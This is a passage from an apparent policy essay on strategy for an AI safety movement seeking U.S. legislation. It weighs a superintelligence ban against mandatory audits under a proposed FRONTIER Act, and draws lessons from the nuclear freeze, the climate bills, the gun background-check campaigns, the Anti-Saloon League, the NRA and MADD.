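Leicht's main worry about timing is that a movement can't easily change its demands. He notes that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, would now be defending an obsolete demand. Members tend to see a new demand as a betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see the number of deaths, but no such count exists for the risk of losing control of AI.

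Green-Lowe thinks delay is the bigger danger. His basic proposal is that nobody should deploy a billion-dollar model without a second opinion, such as from an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, and he thinks almost any version of this would be better than the status quo. He was not especially optimistic that Congress would pass his group's bill immediately. The plan was mainly to have a text ready for a crisis.

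Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was a partial test. The FRONTIER Act was six weeks old, so alarmed legislators had something specific to support. None of the Act has become law, but they would have been in a weaker position without a bill. Leicht's point is more useful as advice on drafting. If the public demand is that independent examiners must check every frontier model, regulators can change the computing threshold without the movement changing its slogan. The FRONTIER Act handles this badly because its threshold can only go up.

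### Arbitrary power and protected companies

A frightened Congress might also give officials powers they will misuse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in November that a president could use a safety law to shut down models whose output he dislikes, and cited the White House's recent treatment of Anthropic. Cato wants a numerical definition of catastrophic risk, a single named agency, and a judge's approval before anyone shuts down a model.

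The FRONTIER Act already has a numerical definition, but it gives the power to suspend models to the secretary of commerce, whom the president can fire. The secretary may never use that power under a president who calls the danger a hoax, or may use it too readily under one with a grudge against a company. Requiring a judge's approval would help prevent overuse and add little delay, since courts can issue emergency orders within hours. It might also win some Republican votes.

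Cato's other condition would require a bigger concession. Cato wants the government to carry the burden of proof, so that developers never have to "prove a negative". Under this rule, a developer could go ahead when nobody knows whether its model is safe. The Declaration's signatories want the reverse for superintelligence, so no bill can fully satisfy both groups.

Industry critics add that regulation may protect the large companies that ask for it. The National reported that Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, compared these companies to AT&T, which he said sought regulation in 1913 and got a 70-year monopoly. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University thought the comparison was inaccurate and supported mandatory safety testing, but he also warned that blanket mandates could do harm.

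The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to help the largest developers build a monopoly, because its heaviest duties fall on them. Capture is more likely to come through the verifiers, who are hired by the companies they check and may be lenient to keep a client. Campaigners could ask that the government assign the verifiers instead, but this change would interest few people at a rally.

### What radical groups do for moderate ones

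Groups that want a ban often say that they make audits look reasonable by comparison. Others worry that these groups discredit everyone who mentions AI risk. Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and have tested how it affects support for the rest of the movement.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always described the same way, and another group in the same movement, which varied in how radical it was. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it and supported it more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

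That last result weakens the usual argument about a ban. Politely asking Congress to prohibit superintelligence combines a radical aim with ordinary tactics, and that combination did not help the moderates. Radical tactics could help them, but in earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protest reduced support for the movement that used it.

A British study found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people before and after Just Stop Oil's motorway blockades in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also increased their support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This is a correlation, and people who were becoming more sympathetic to the climate movement may have noticed both groups.

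Leicht reads the research as showing that moderates benefit only when the public can tell them apart from the radicals. AI groups are hard to tell apart because few voters know any of their names, some share funders, and one of them, the Future of Life Institute, backs both a ban on superintelligence and narrower rules. None of these studies measured what legislators or their staff think, so they can't show whether a protest outside an AI company makes a Senate office more willing to discuss audits.

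### Asking for a ban or for audits

| | Ban on superintelligence | Mandatory audits |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Simple and urgent | Widely popular, but dull |
| Meetings in Congress | Gets the danger discussed, but has few likely Republican votes | Gives the office a bipartisan bill and wording to negotiate |
| Safety if enacted | Potentially large, if the definition works and other countries join | Depends on what happens when a model fails |

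It is easier to recruit people for a ban than for transparency rules, which Leicht concedes are too small to rally a movement. In a 2025 poll, 30% of adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only once someone had shown it was safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Even ban campaigns draw more people when their demands are simple. Earlier American AI safety protests drew about 25 people, Understanding AI reports, while the San Francisco march in March drew 200 by asking each company to agree to pause if all the others did.

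In a congressional office, by contrast, narrow demands have the advantage. An aide can act this week on a request to co-sponsor the FRONTIER Act or change a clause in it. She can do much less about a request for a ban that Trump would veto, although a constituent who explains why he wants a ban may be the first person to talk to her about the risk of human extinction from AI.

The dispute about safety is harder to settle. Leicht expects Congress to turn a popular demand for a pause into a bad law that stops data centres at home without limiting what companies do internally or what other countries build. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that security officials would oppose a pause that bound only the United States, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht answers that this scenario requires a movement strong enough to force a pause through Congress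 but too weak to stop officials from delaying it.

The same reply to Leicht makes a good point against audits: they are meant to find out whether a model is too dangerous, but the people who propose them seldom say what should happen if it is. The FRONTIER Act partly answers this with the secretary of commerce's power to suspend a model, but the danger may outlast a 90-day order.

A conditional demand would close much of the gap between the two. It would bar companies from training or releasing a more powerful model until independent examiners have found it safe. The 34% in the poll want something close to this, and so do the Declaration's signatories. The demand is short enough for a placard, and it would both ban any system that nobody can show to be safe and require audits. It would still be much stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which lets developers go ahead unless someone stops them.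 Volunteers in Nebraska could ask their senators to co-sponsor that bill and add an amendment requiring models to pass an audit before release.

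## Campaigns with mass support that fell short in Congress

For the third premise to hold, organised support has to carry a bill past everyone who can stop it, which takes much more than the one vote volunteers win by persuading a Nebraska senator to co-sponsor it. Three earlier campaigns had public opinion on their side but failed in the Senate. In 1983 the Senate rejected a freeze on nuclear weapons, in 2010 it let a climate bill die without a vote, and in 2013 it fell six votes short of advancing wider background checks on gun buyers. Each campaign later got part of what it wanted, usually in a weaker form.

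### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, told a meeting of American peace groups that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons. The groups had been asking only the United States to stop. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published the following April, asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, but did not ask either to give up weapons it already had.

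Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes a plan for 1980 to 1984 in which the campaign would win over peace groups, large interest groups and the wider public before turning to elections. To the leaders' dismay, local supporters put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts as early as November 1980, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. In WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, one organiser calls the referendum a marvellous tool for educating people, because it gave activists a reason to hold house meetings and rallies and to run television spots.

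By mid-1982 the freeze campaign was active in three-quarters of congressional districts. It ran mostly on volunteers' time, so its budget is a poor measure of its size. Its rally in New York's Central Park on 12 June drew about 750,000 people according to Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, or nearly a million according to Wittner. More than 2.3 million people signed its petitions. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, and it lost in only one state and three localities. Nukewatch reports that about 18 million people voted on it, 60% of them in favour. Support averaged 72% in polls from 1982 and 1983.

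Congress was slower to agree. The House rejected an immediate freeze by two votes in 1982, according to Hewitt and Lawson. Democrats then gained 26 seats in the midterms, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. To win passage, its sponsors had accepted an amendment that would end the freeze if the two countries did not then agree on reductions. Later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. In October the Republican-controlled Senate set the freeze aside by 58 votes to 40.

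A win in the Senate would not have been enough either, because the resolution called on the president to negotiate with Moscow, and President Ronald Reagan opposed it. His administration formed a group with members from the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department, and administration officials toured the country to speak against the freeze. Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it.

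Historians disagree about whether the freeze changed Reagan's policy anyway. Wittner thinks it did. In April 1982, a month after Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced their freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The International Disarmament Institute notes that in May he offered the Soviet Union talks on cutting long-range weapons. In late 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. That remark is better evidence than the speeches, because he made it in private and tied the idea to political pressure.

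Other historians explain the change differently. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) dates it to January 1984 and attributes it largely to Reagan's fear of accidental war, after a NATO exercise that had alarmed Soviet leaders. Paul Lettow (2005) argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the campaign existed. Some of Reagan's admirers credit his arms build-up with forcing the Soviet Union to bargain. The first major treaty came in 1987, when the movement had dwindled and Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. Gorbachev said that antiwar movements had influenced his thinking, but he had many other reasons to cut military spending.

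The campaign probably made Reagan talk about peace sooner than he otherwise would have, but its effect on the treaties is much harder to establish. One of its demands became law in 1992, when Hatfield and two colleagues attached a moratorium on nuclear tests to an appropriations bill that President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since.

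### The climate bill of 2009–10

In the 2008 presidential election, both parties' candidates supported cap and trade, a system in which the government limits total greenhouse gas emissions and companies trade permits to emit. The details came largely from the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, in which the heads of large environmental groups bargained with more than two dozen chief executives. Members paid $100,000 a year. The environmental groups expected the companies to bring Republican votes.

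The House passed the bill by 219 to 212 in June 2009, with 44 Democrats against it and eight Republicans in favour. It would have failed without those eight. Democrats briefly had 60 seats in the Senate, but some of their senators came from states that depended on coal or oil, and the bill never reached a vote there. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up on it in July 2010.

Theda Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, argues in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that the campaign for a cap-and-trade climate bill failed because it bargained in Washington without organised support across the states. She compares it with the campaign for the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that passed in March 2010 during the same recession and under the same president.

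In the climate campaign, Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection alone had $80 million to $100 million a year and spent much of it on advertising. The main new group in the health campaign, Health Care for America Now, had $47 million for two years, which it spent on a network of unions, consumer groups and community organisations in dozens of states. Organisations on its steering committee had to commit two staff members and at least $500,000 in cash and other resources. In each state, the group contracted a lead organisation to organise local events and put pressure on legislators.

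This network mattered most when the health bill was close to collapse. In January 2010 Republicans won a special election in Massachusetts, and Senate Democrats lost their sixtieth vote. Health Care for America Now had campaigned for a public insurance plan, which the final bill left out, but its members dropped that demand and kept pressing nervous Democrats to pass the bill without it. The climate bill had no comparable network. Clean Energy Works, which put about 200 organisers into 28 states, started only after the House vote.

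Skocpol also thinks the partnership's bargaining favored the companies. A company could help write the bill while its trade association lobbied against it. The environmental groups had no strategy besides a deal, so they kept making concessions.

In May 2009 only 24% of voters told pollsters they understood what "cap and trade" meant. The campaign's advertisements made general promises of better jobs and less pollution, while opponents said the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year. That summer conservative Tea Party protesters confronted Democrats at town-hall meetings. In 2010 their movement helped defeat several Republican incumbents in primaries, including Bob Inglis of South Carolina, who had supported action on climate change.

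Skocpol's critics offered other explanations. Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of the partnership, wrote in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that the partnership was the main reason the bill passed the House. He thought the strategy was sound but poorly executed, and that the opening after the 2008 election was too short to build a movement. He also blamed the recession, the oil industry's money and Obama's decision to put health care first. The recession must have made higher energy prices harder to sell, but it can't fully explain the bill's failure, because Congress passed the health law with unemployment near 10%. Grist cites a 2019 study that estimated lobbying reduced the bill's chances by 13%.

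Joe Romm, also writing in Grist, blamed the filibuster. He thought the worst mistake was not using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Skocpol, in *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, replied that in April 2009 more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. Many of them did not want to be the deciding vote.

David Roberts agreed with Skocpol that the Republican Party's move to the right had doomed the partnership's strategy, but he doubted her remedy. He pointed out in Grist that Health Care for America Now won over no Republicans. Its task was to hold together a party that already wanted a health law. A climate bill needed either Republicans or coal-state Democrats, and a similar network might have won over neither.

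Skocpol's comparison is good evidence that organised supporters can stop allies from giving up but, given Roberts's objection, not that the same methods would win the Republican votes an AI safety bill needs.

### What changed before the 2022 climate law

In 2006 about 1,000 people marched to Burlington, Vermont, with the writer Bill McKibben. A local newspaper called it the largest climate march ever, according to Sierra's *A People's History of the Inflation Reduction Act*. By 2014 climate groups could bring hundreds of thousands of people onto the streets of New York. In November 2018 about 200 members of the Sunrise Movement, a youth group, occupied Nancy Pelosi's office to demand a plan for jobs and clean energy. Candidates for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination then competed over how much they would spend on climate.

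Preparation inside Congress was just as important. The New Republic reports that soon after the sit-in Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, hired Adrian Deveny, an aide who wanted to pass climate policy through reconciliation. They spent two years collecting proposals from committees and other offices that could go into such a bill. Much of the work was done by the time Democrats won the White House and both chambers in the 2020 elections.

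The policy had also changed from capping emissions to mostly paying companies and households to use cleaner energy. Negotiators removed the new bill's largest penalty, a fee on electricity companies that missed their targets, and left about $369 billion in incentives, according to Cipher News' *Forget sticks, Congress embraces carrots to tackle climate change*. The fossil fuel industry had fought the 2009 bill hard but resisted this one less, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Politics shift on climate change*. In August 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act passed the Senate by 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie and every Republican opposed.

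Joe Manchin, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, had the deciding vote on the Inflation Reduction Act, and people still disagree about why he supported it. The Nation's *We Can Thank Green New Dealers for the Inflation Reduction Act* credits the movement with making clean-energy spending a priority that Democrats had to pass. Breakthrough Institute's *Joe Manchin* credits Manchin, who had long supported subsidies and opposed emissions caps. The Belfer Center reports that Leah Stokes, a political scientist who took part in the campaign, thinks outside pressure, including an article she wrote, brought him back after he had walked away. But activists had confronted Manchin at his houseboat in 2021, and the talks broke down soon afterwards. The movement probably did more to get climate onto the party's agenda than to change his mind, and he decided what the law could contain.

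This makes the 2022 law a poor precedent for compulsory AI audits. It passed after its drafters removed most of its mandatory requirements, and an AI safety bill consists mostly of such requirements. Reconciliation is also poorly suited to mandatory rules, as Ted Cruz found with his moratorium on state AI laws. Even a measure that qualified for reconciliation would need the president's signature.

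The law also did not last. Its designers expected factories in Republican areas to protect it, and nearly three-quarters of the investment it prompted went to states that voted for Trump in 2024. But only 18 House Republicans signed an August 2024 letter asking to keep parts of it. Every signatory still in Congress when the repeal bill came up in 2025 voted for the bill, and Trump signed it that July. In a spring 2025 survey, only 35% of voters had heard "a lot" or "some" about the law.

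Phil Aroneanu saw some of this first-hand. Before he became director of Irreplaceable, the campaign to halt frontier AI development, he was an executive at Climate United, a non-profit that received a grant of nearly $7 billion under the law. The Trump administration froze the grant and then terminated it.

### Background checks on gun buyers

On 14 December 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April the Senate voted on an amendment from Manchin and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, to require background checks for sales at gun shows and online. Federal law already required checks for sales by licensed dealers. In polls, around nine in ten Americans supported checks on all buyers.

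The amendment got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats had 55 seats. Four Republicans voted for it and five Democrats voted against it, including Reid, who switched his vote so that Senate rules would let him bring it back. If every Democrat had voted yes, it would still have been one vote short. If it had passed the Senate, it would then have gone to a House with a Republican majority.

Many people who favoured background checks evidently did not much mind the bill's defeat. In a Pew poll taken days after the vote, only 47% said they were angry or disappointed, while 39% said they were relieved or very happy.

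Kristin Goss, a political scientist at Duke University, had spent years asking why gun control, a popular cause, had no mass movement. The usual answer is the strength of the National Rifle Association (NRA), which had three to four million members. In *America's Missing Popular Movement for Gun Control*, Goss accepts that the NRA is powerful but also finds weaknesses on the gun-control side. Gun-control groups had tens of thousands of followers and offered them nothing comparable to the NRA's magazines, sports facilities and social events. Foundations were wary of the subject, and their grants could not pay for election work or some kinds of lobbying.

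The groups had also lost their most natural allies. In the 1930s the General Federation of Women's Clubs, with two million members, spoke up in Congress for gun control. Large women's federations with local branches later declined, and small professional organisations replaced them.

Goss's final explanation is that early campaigners lobbied for handgun bans, which frightened gun owners and made it easier for the NRA to refuse any compromise. The summary of her book *Disarmed* on her website contrasts this strategy with seeking incremental change in towns and states, which they did not do. If she is right, a campaign that begins with a national ban on superintelligence runs a similar risk, though such a ban would not take away anything people already own.

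The kind of movement Goss had found missing began the day after Sandy Hook, when Shannon Watts started a Facebook page for mothers who wanted to take on the gun lobby. The page became Moms Demand Action. Watts had run a 40-person communications team at a health insurer, and she found that experience "hugely helpful", according to MPR News' *A million-mom army and a billionaire take on the NRA* (2016). Her group was four months old when the Senate voted, so the vote is weak evidence of what an established movement could have done.

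Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, by contrast had money and a coalition of mayors but few volunteers. In 2014 his organisation and Watts's joined to form Everytown for Gun Safety, and he pledged $50 million. By 2023 Moms Demand Action had a chapter in every state and more than 10 million supporters, according to Watts (2023). A count that high must include many people who have done little more than sign up.

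After the defeat in Congress, Everytown put much of its effort into the states, where the NRA had run "basically unopposed for 30 years", according to Future Hindsight's *Everytown for Gun Safety*. It also learned how far polls can overstate support. In 2014, 59% of Washington State voters approved wider background checks. Two years later Nevada approved them by less than one percentage point, and Maine rejected them by 52% to 48%, although polls had shown large majorities in favour.

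Congress acted only after another school massacre, in May 2022, when a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. A month later it passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, by 65 to 33 in the Senate and 234 to 193 in the House. The Act strengthened background checks on buyers under 21, gave states money for laws that let courts take guns from dangerous people, and clarified which sellers need a licence and so have to run checks. It did not require checks on all the sales that the 2013 amendment would have covered. In *Shannon Watts*, Lucy McBath, a Georgia congresswoman and former Moms Demand Action spokesperson whose son died in a shooting, called it the first meaningful gun-safety package in nearly three decades.

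Sandy Hook was at least as shocking as Uvalde, but no federal gun law followed it, so the shock of Uvalde can't fully explain the 2022 law. A guest on WNYC Studios' *The Culture of Gun Violence* argued that gun-control groups were stronger and the NRA weaker than in 2013. The NRA had been through a financial scandal and a failed bankruptcy filing. But the 2022 bill was also much more modest than the 2013 one, so comparing the two votes can't show how much of the difference in outcome was due to the movement.

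The election calendar also helped. Of the fifteen Republican senators who voted for the law, four were retiring that year and only two were soon up for reelection. Campaigners for an AI bill could start with Republican senators who are retiring or won't face reelection soon, including any who win new terms this November.

### What the three cases have in common

| | Nuclear freeze | Climate bill | Background checks |
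|---|---|---|---|
| Support in polls | 72% | Wide in principle, but few understood the policy | About 90% |
| Organisation at the time of defeat | Volunteers in most districts | Well-funded Washington groups | A new network and older, small groups |
| House | Passed, 278–149 | Passed, 219–212 | No vote |
| Senate | Lost, 40–58 | No vote | 54–46, with 60 needed |
| Main obstacle | Republican Senate and president | Filibuster, coal-state Democrats | Filibuster |
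| Later result | Treaties from 1987, test moratorium in 1992 | Subsidies in 2022, largely repealed in 2025 | Narrower law in 2022 |

Each campaign had more support in polls than in actual votes. The freeze had 72% in surveys and 60% at the ballot box, and support for background checks fell much further in Maine. The 86% who favour independent safety standards for AI companies have not yet heard a well-funded campaign against a particular bill. If support for those standards fell as far as support for background checks did in Maine, it would be below half.

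The partial successes were also slow. The test moratorium came nine years after the House vote on the freeze, and the two gun votes were also nine years apart. Climate campaigners waited twelve years after their defeat in the Senate for a partial success. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years can't plan on a second attempt a decade from now.

The freeze had organised volunteers across most of the country and still lost, so Skocpol's diagnosis doesn't fit all three cases. A stronger network might have saved the climate bill, or at least forced a vote on it. The freeze's main problem in 1983 was that its opponents held the Senate and the White House.

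These three cases were chosen because they failed, so they can't show how often popular campaigns fail. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that only about 43% of policy changes with 80% support happened, which is a better guide to the odds. The cases do show that wide support is not enough.

These failed campaigns are weaker evidence about why campaigns fail, because successful campaigns often faced the same obstacles. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 met a long filibuster, and 21 Democratic senators voted against the final bill. It passed because 27 of the 33 Republican senators voted for it.

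AI safety has some advantages over these causes. Audits of AI companies would not visibly raise household bills, as a carbon cap might, and no group like gun owners would feel that the government wanted to take something from them. Congress can require audits at home without any foreign government's agreement. Of the three, the freeze is probably the closest match, since it too responded to fear of a catastrophe that had not happened, under a president who called the campaign misguided. It faced less organised opposition among ordinary voters than the climate bill or gun control, but still got only 40 votes in the Senate.

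## How single-issue groups have kept influence for decades

The campaign for background checks waited nine years for its second chance in Congress, and the climate campaign waited twelve. A group has to survive such a wait and, if it wins, stop later Congresses from undoing the law. The fifth premise is that an AI safety movement could last long enough to do both.

A single-issue group has durable influence if it can still shape legislators' votes after its issue has left the news. Anyone can check whether its members renew in years when nothing dramatic happens and whether it keeps working after its founder leaves. Other signs are that it wins again after its first law and defeats attempts to repeal or weaken what it won.

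AI campaigners would need this kind of influence soon after a first victory. If the FRONTIER Act became law in mid-2027, companies' first safety plans would be due six months before a new president took office. A movement that broke up after the signing would have no say in how the new administration enforced the law.

### The Anti-Saloon League

The minister Howard Hyde Russell founded the Anti-Saloon League in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893, with the sole aim of abolishing alcohol. Temperance was already an old cause with hundreds of thousands of supporters, but the older groups had taken on too many subjects, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union also campaigned for vegetarianism and public ownership of utilities, and the Prohibition Party had a policy on the post office.

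The Anti-Saloon League grew slowly at first. In the 1890s its leaders had to raise money for their own salaries, according to Westerville Public Library's *Growing Influence*. By 1908 all but four states had a league, and the number of churches working with the League more than doubled between 1905 and 1915.

The churches gave the League an audience every Sunday, a steady source of donations and a way to reach voters in almost every town. Paid superintendents ran the state leagues. Russell believed in selecting leaders rather than electing them, so the superintendents answered to the organisation. Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011) compares the League to a corporation, with lawyers, statisticians, publicists and researchers on its staff and money from John D. Rockefeller as well as the churches. The League combined a professional headquarters with a local network that the churches had already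 built.

Wayne Wheeler, one of the Anti-Saloon League's first full-time employees, worked out how to win elections with a minority. "I do it the way the bosses do it, with minorities," he told the journalist Lincoln Steffens. If 10% of voters care most about banning alcohol and the rest split evenly between two candidates, that 10% can decide the election by voting together, though they would cast only 10% of the votes in a referendum on alcohol. The League therefore backed any candidate of either party who would vote to ban alcohol, even one who drank.

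The method works only if the 10% will abandon their usual party, and in Ohio they did. The League opposed 70 sitting legislators, nearly half the legislature, and all of them lost. In 1905 it opposed the Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had insisted on changes to a bill letting towns vote to ban saloons. Herrick had won two years earlier by the largest margin in the state's history. The League held more than 300 rallies against him. On the Thursday before the election, Wheeler obtained a letter in which the brewers' association asked its members to help Herrick quietly, and by Sunday he had sent thousands of copies to churches. Herrick lost, while every other Republican running statewide won.

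That result is good evidence that many League voters put the alcohol issue above party. By contrast, most Republicans who opposed a local data-centre project in 2026 still voted Republican.

The League campaigned first in towns, then in states, and then nationally. By 1913, nearly half of the United States by area was dry, according to Humanities. That year Congress overrode President William Howard Taft's veto of a ban on shipping alcohol into dry states. The new income tax also removed a strong argument against national prohibition, which was that the federal government had relied on liquor taxes for up to 40% of its revenue. In December 1914 the House voted 197 to 190 for a prohibition amendment, short of the two-thirds it needed. Congress passed the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, and enough states had ratified it by January 1919, 26 years after the League began.

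Historians disagree about how much of this the League could have done in peacetime. *Humanities* considers prohibition unlikely without the First World War, which let the League present beer as a German product and a waste of grain. But in November 1916, five months before the United States entered the war, voters elected the Congress that later passed the amendment. Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* credits the League with electing the necessary two-thirds majorities that year, and 23 states already had some form of dry law. The war probably did more to speed up ratification, which took only 394 days, than to get the amendment through Congress.

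Few groups have had as much control over the enforcement of their own law as the Anti-Saloon League. Its leader Wayne Wheeler helped draft the Volstead Act, which set the rules for prohibition, and had a large say in hiring at the bureau that enforced it. The act was stricter than many supporters had expected. People in the cities kept drinking, and immigrants felt that the League had singled them out.

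The League also had trouble replacing its leaders. It had managed the first change well, when Purley Baker took over from Russell in 1903 and turned a loose group of state leagues into a national federation. But according to Westerville Public Library's *Post-Ratification*, when Baker died in 1924, the succession was fought over by Wheeler, who wanted strict enforcement, and Ernest Cherrington, who wanted to educate the public. The same year, a jury convicted the head of the New York league over his handling of its money. Wheeler died in 1927, and the following year Time's *To Make a Better Country* said the League had not been the same since.

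Then the Depression made the jobs and taxes from legal alcohol look attractive. Westerville Public Library's *The Unraveling of National Prohibition* reports that by 1932 both parties had promised to do something about repeal. The League had spent a quarter of a century winning Prohibition, and the states completed its repeal in December 1933, less than fourteen years after it took effect.

Its method probably contributed to that. An organised minority can win a law that most people only tolerate, but it will struggle to keep that law if most people come to dislike it. Independent safety standards for AI companies start from a better position. They have 86% support and would restrict a handful of developers rather than everyone who drinks alcohol.

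### The National Rifle Association

Union Army veterans founded the NRA in 1871 to teach marksmanship. It still offers training, magazines and competitions, so members have a reason to renew in years when Congress isn't considering a gun bill. An AI safety group offers its members little besides the cause, so they are harder to retain when AI safety is out of the news.

The political scientist Matthew Lacombe studied editorials from 1930 to 2008 in the NRA's magazine, *American Rifleman*, to learn why members write to Congress, which the group's services don't explain. Nearly three-quarters described gun regulation as an attack on gun owners' identity, according to Good Authority's *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership*. The editorials seldom relied on technical evidence about crime. Lacombe also read letters about gun control in four newspapers over the same period,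 and nearly two-thirds of the pro-gun letters used similar language about "us gun owners".

Columbia Journalism Review describes one such editorial by Wayne LaPierre, who led the NRA for more than thirty years. Writing about a bill to regulate sales at gun shows, he called buyers "peaceable Americans" and the bill's supporters "our enemies", then asked readers to write, call or email Congress. Even readers who knew nothing about the bill would know which side they were on and what to do next.

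The letters can't prove that the NRA taught people to think this way. Both the editors and the letter writers may have drawn on an older gun culture, and newspapers choose which letters to print. A survey study by Lacombe and Howat gives some support for the idea that it did. People who identified strongly as gun owners were more willing to act against gun regulation, whether or not they owned a gun, and those who had contact with the NRA identified more strongly. But people who already identify strongly as gun owners are also more likely to join the NRA.

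Worry about AI has not given people a comparable identity. The Future of Life Institute's coalition calls itself "pro-human", but almost everybody would accept that description, so it doesn't distinguish members from other people. Campaigners may do better by appealing to identities people already have, such as teacher, nurse or parent.

The NRA uses grades to turn its members' shared identity into votes. Its political committee grades candidates from A+ to F on their record, public statements and answers to a questionnaire. A candidate who leaves the questionnaire blank may get a question mark, which the NRA tells members to read as a sign of indifference or hostility. Members can check a candidate's grade before they vote instead of following Congress. Legislators know that members use the grades, and they can expect a vote on even an obscure amendment to affect their own.

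Members also kept the organisation political. In 1977 its leaders planned to move the headquarters from Washington to Colorado and concentrate on sport. At the annual meeting, members voted to replace them with people who wanted to fight gun laws. Congress loosened the main federal gun law in 1986, let a ban on many semi-automatic rifles expire in 2004, and in 2005 protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

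The NRA has since come close to collapse. New York's attorney general sued in 2020 to dissolve it, accusing its executives of spending its money on themselves. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2021, but a judge threw out the case because the NRA had not filed in good faith. LaPierre resigned in January 2024, and the next month a jury found that his misconduct had cost the organisation $5.4 million. Its income from dues roughly halved between 2018 and 2022. Lacombe (2021) had already suggested in *A Culmination and a Crossroads* that 2020 might be a turning point.

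Gun owners have still kept much of their influence. Congress passed a modest gun law in 2022, but in 2025 it cut the $200 federal tax on silencers to zero, in the same budget bill from which senators struck the AI moratorium. Other gun-rights groups had taken up some of the lobbying, and Republican legislators still expected gun owners to vote.

The NRA's influence now depends on the Republican Party. In 2010 dozens of House Democrats had an A rating from the NRA, and by 2020 almost none did. A movement for AI safety could also grade candidates, but it would need candidates from both parties to earn high grades.

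### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

In May 1980 a drunk driver killed Candace Lightner's 13-year-old daughter, Cari, in California. Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) that year. According to MADD, by October she and Cindi Lamb, a Maryland mother whose baby a drunk driver had paralysed, were among the parents campaigning in Washington, where the group held its first national press conference.

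Its first mission statement put helping victims and their families ahead of public awareness. Helping them gave chapters work when no bill was pending. It also brought in victims' relatives, whom legislators found harder to refuse than lobbyists with statistics. Candlelight vigils began in California and spread to chapters across the country.

MADD grew quickly, from about 100 chapters at the end of 1982 to 320 by 1985, according to EBSCO's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)*. *This Day in History May 3rd* (2016) reports that it had about 600,000 volunteers and donors by then, though donors must have made up a large share. In 1981, California set a minimum fine for drunk drivers and allowed up to four years in prison for repeat offenders. Corrections1 counts 129 new laws against drunk driving by 1983.

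In July 1984 Reagan signed a law that cut federal highway grants to states with a drinking age below 21. He had opposed the idea until June because he thought states should decide. All 50 states had adopted a drinking age of 21 by 1988, according to MADD (2020). No other group here went from its founding to a major federal law within four years.

Several things besides MADD made the drinking-age law easy to pass. Many states had lowered the age in the early 1970s, so researchers could compare deaths before and after. The law restricted people aged 18 to 20, few of whom vote. Sponsors attached the measure to a bill on highway safety grants, and it required no new agency. An AI audit law has none of these advantages, except that sponsors could also attach it to a larger bill. Reagan's change of mind is more encouraging for AI campaigners because it shows that a president can accept a federal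 rule he has opposed on principle if the issue is popular enough and the rule is narrow.

MADD also kept its influence after its founder, Lightner, left in 1985 following a dispute with the board. In 1994 she lobbied for a restaurant trade group against lowering the legal blood-alcohol limit to 0.08%, one of MADD's main goals. Congress nevertheless pressed states to adopt the lower limit in 2000, again by threatening to withhold highway money from those that refused.

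By then MADD was run largely by professionals. It had moved its national office to Texas in 1983, and it used computerised direct mail to raise money from people who might never attend a meeting. It also kept its local chapters, and has had more than 600 since the start of this century. Paid staff could remember what Congress had promised and follow up years later. The group was still using the drinking-age law as a model for new legislation in its statement on the law's fortieth anniversary (MADD, 2024).

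Even so, it can't always get an agency to act. In 2021 Congress told the federal road-safety agency to write a rule requiring new cars to have technology that stops drunk people from driving. The agency missed the November 2024 deadline. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act should expect similar delays from the Commerce Department.

### Mobilising and organising

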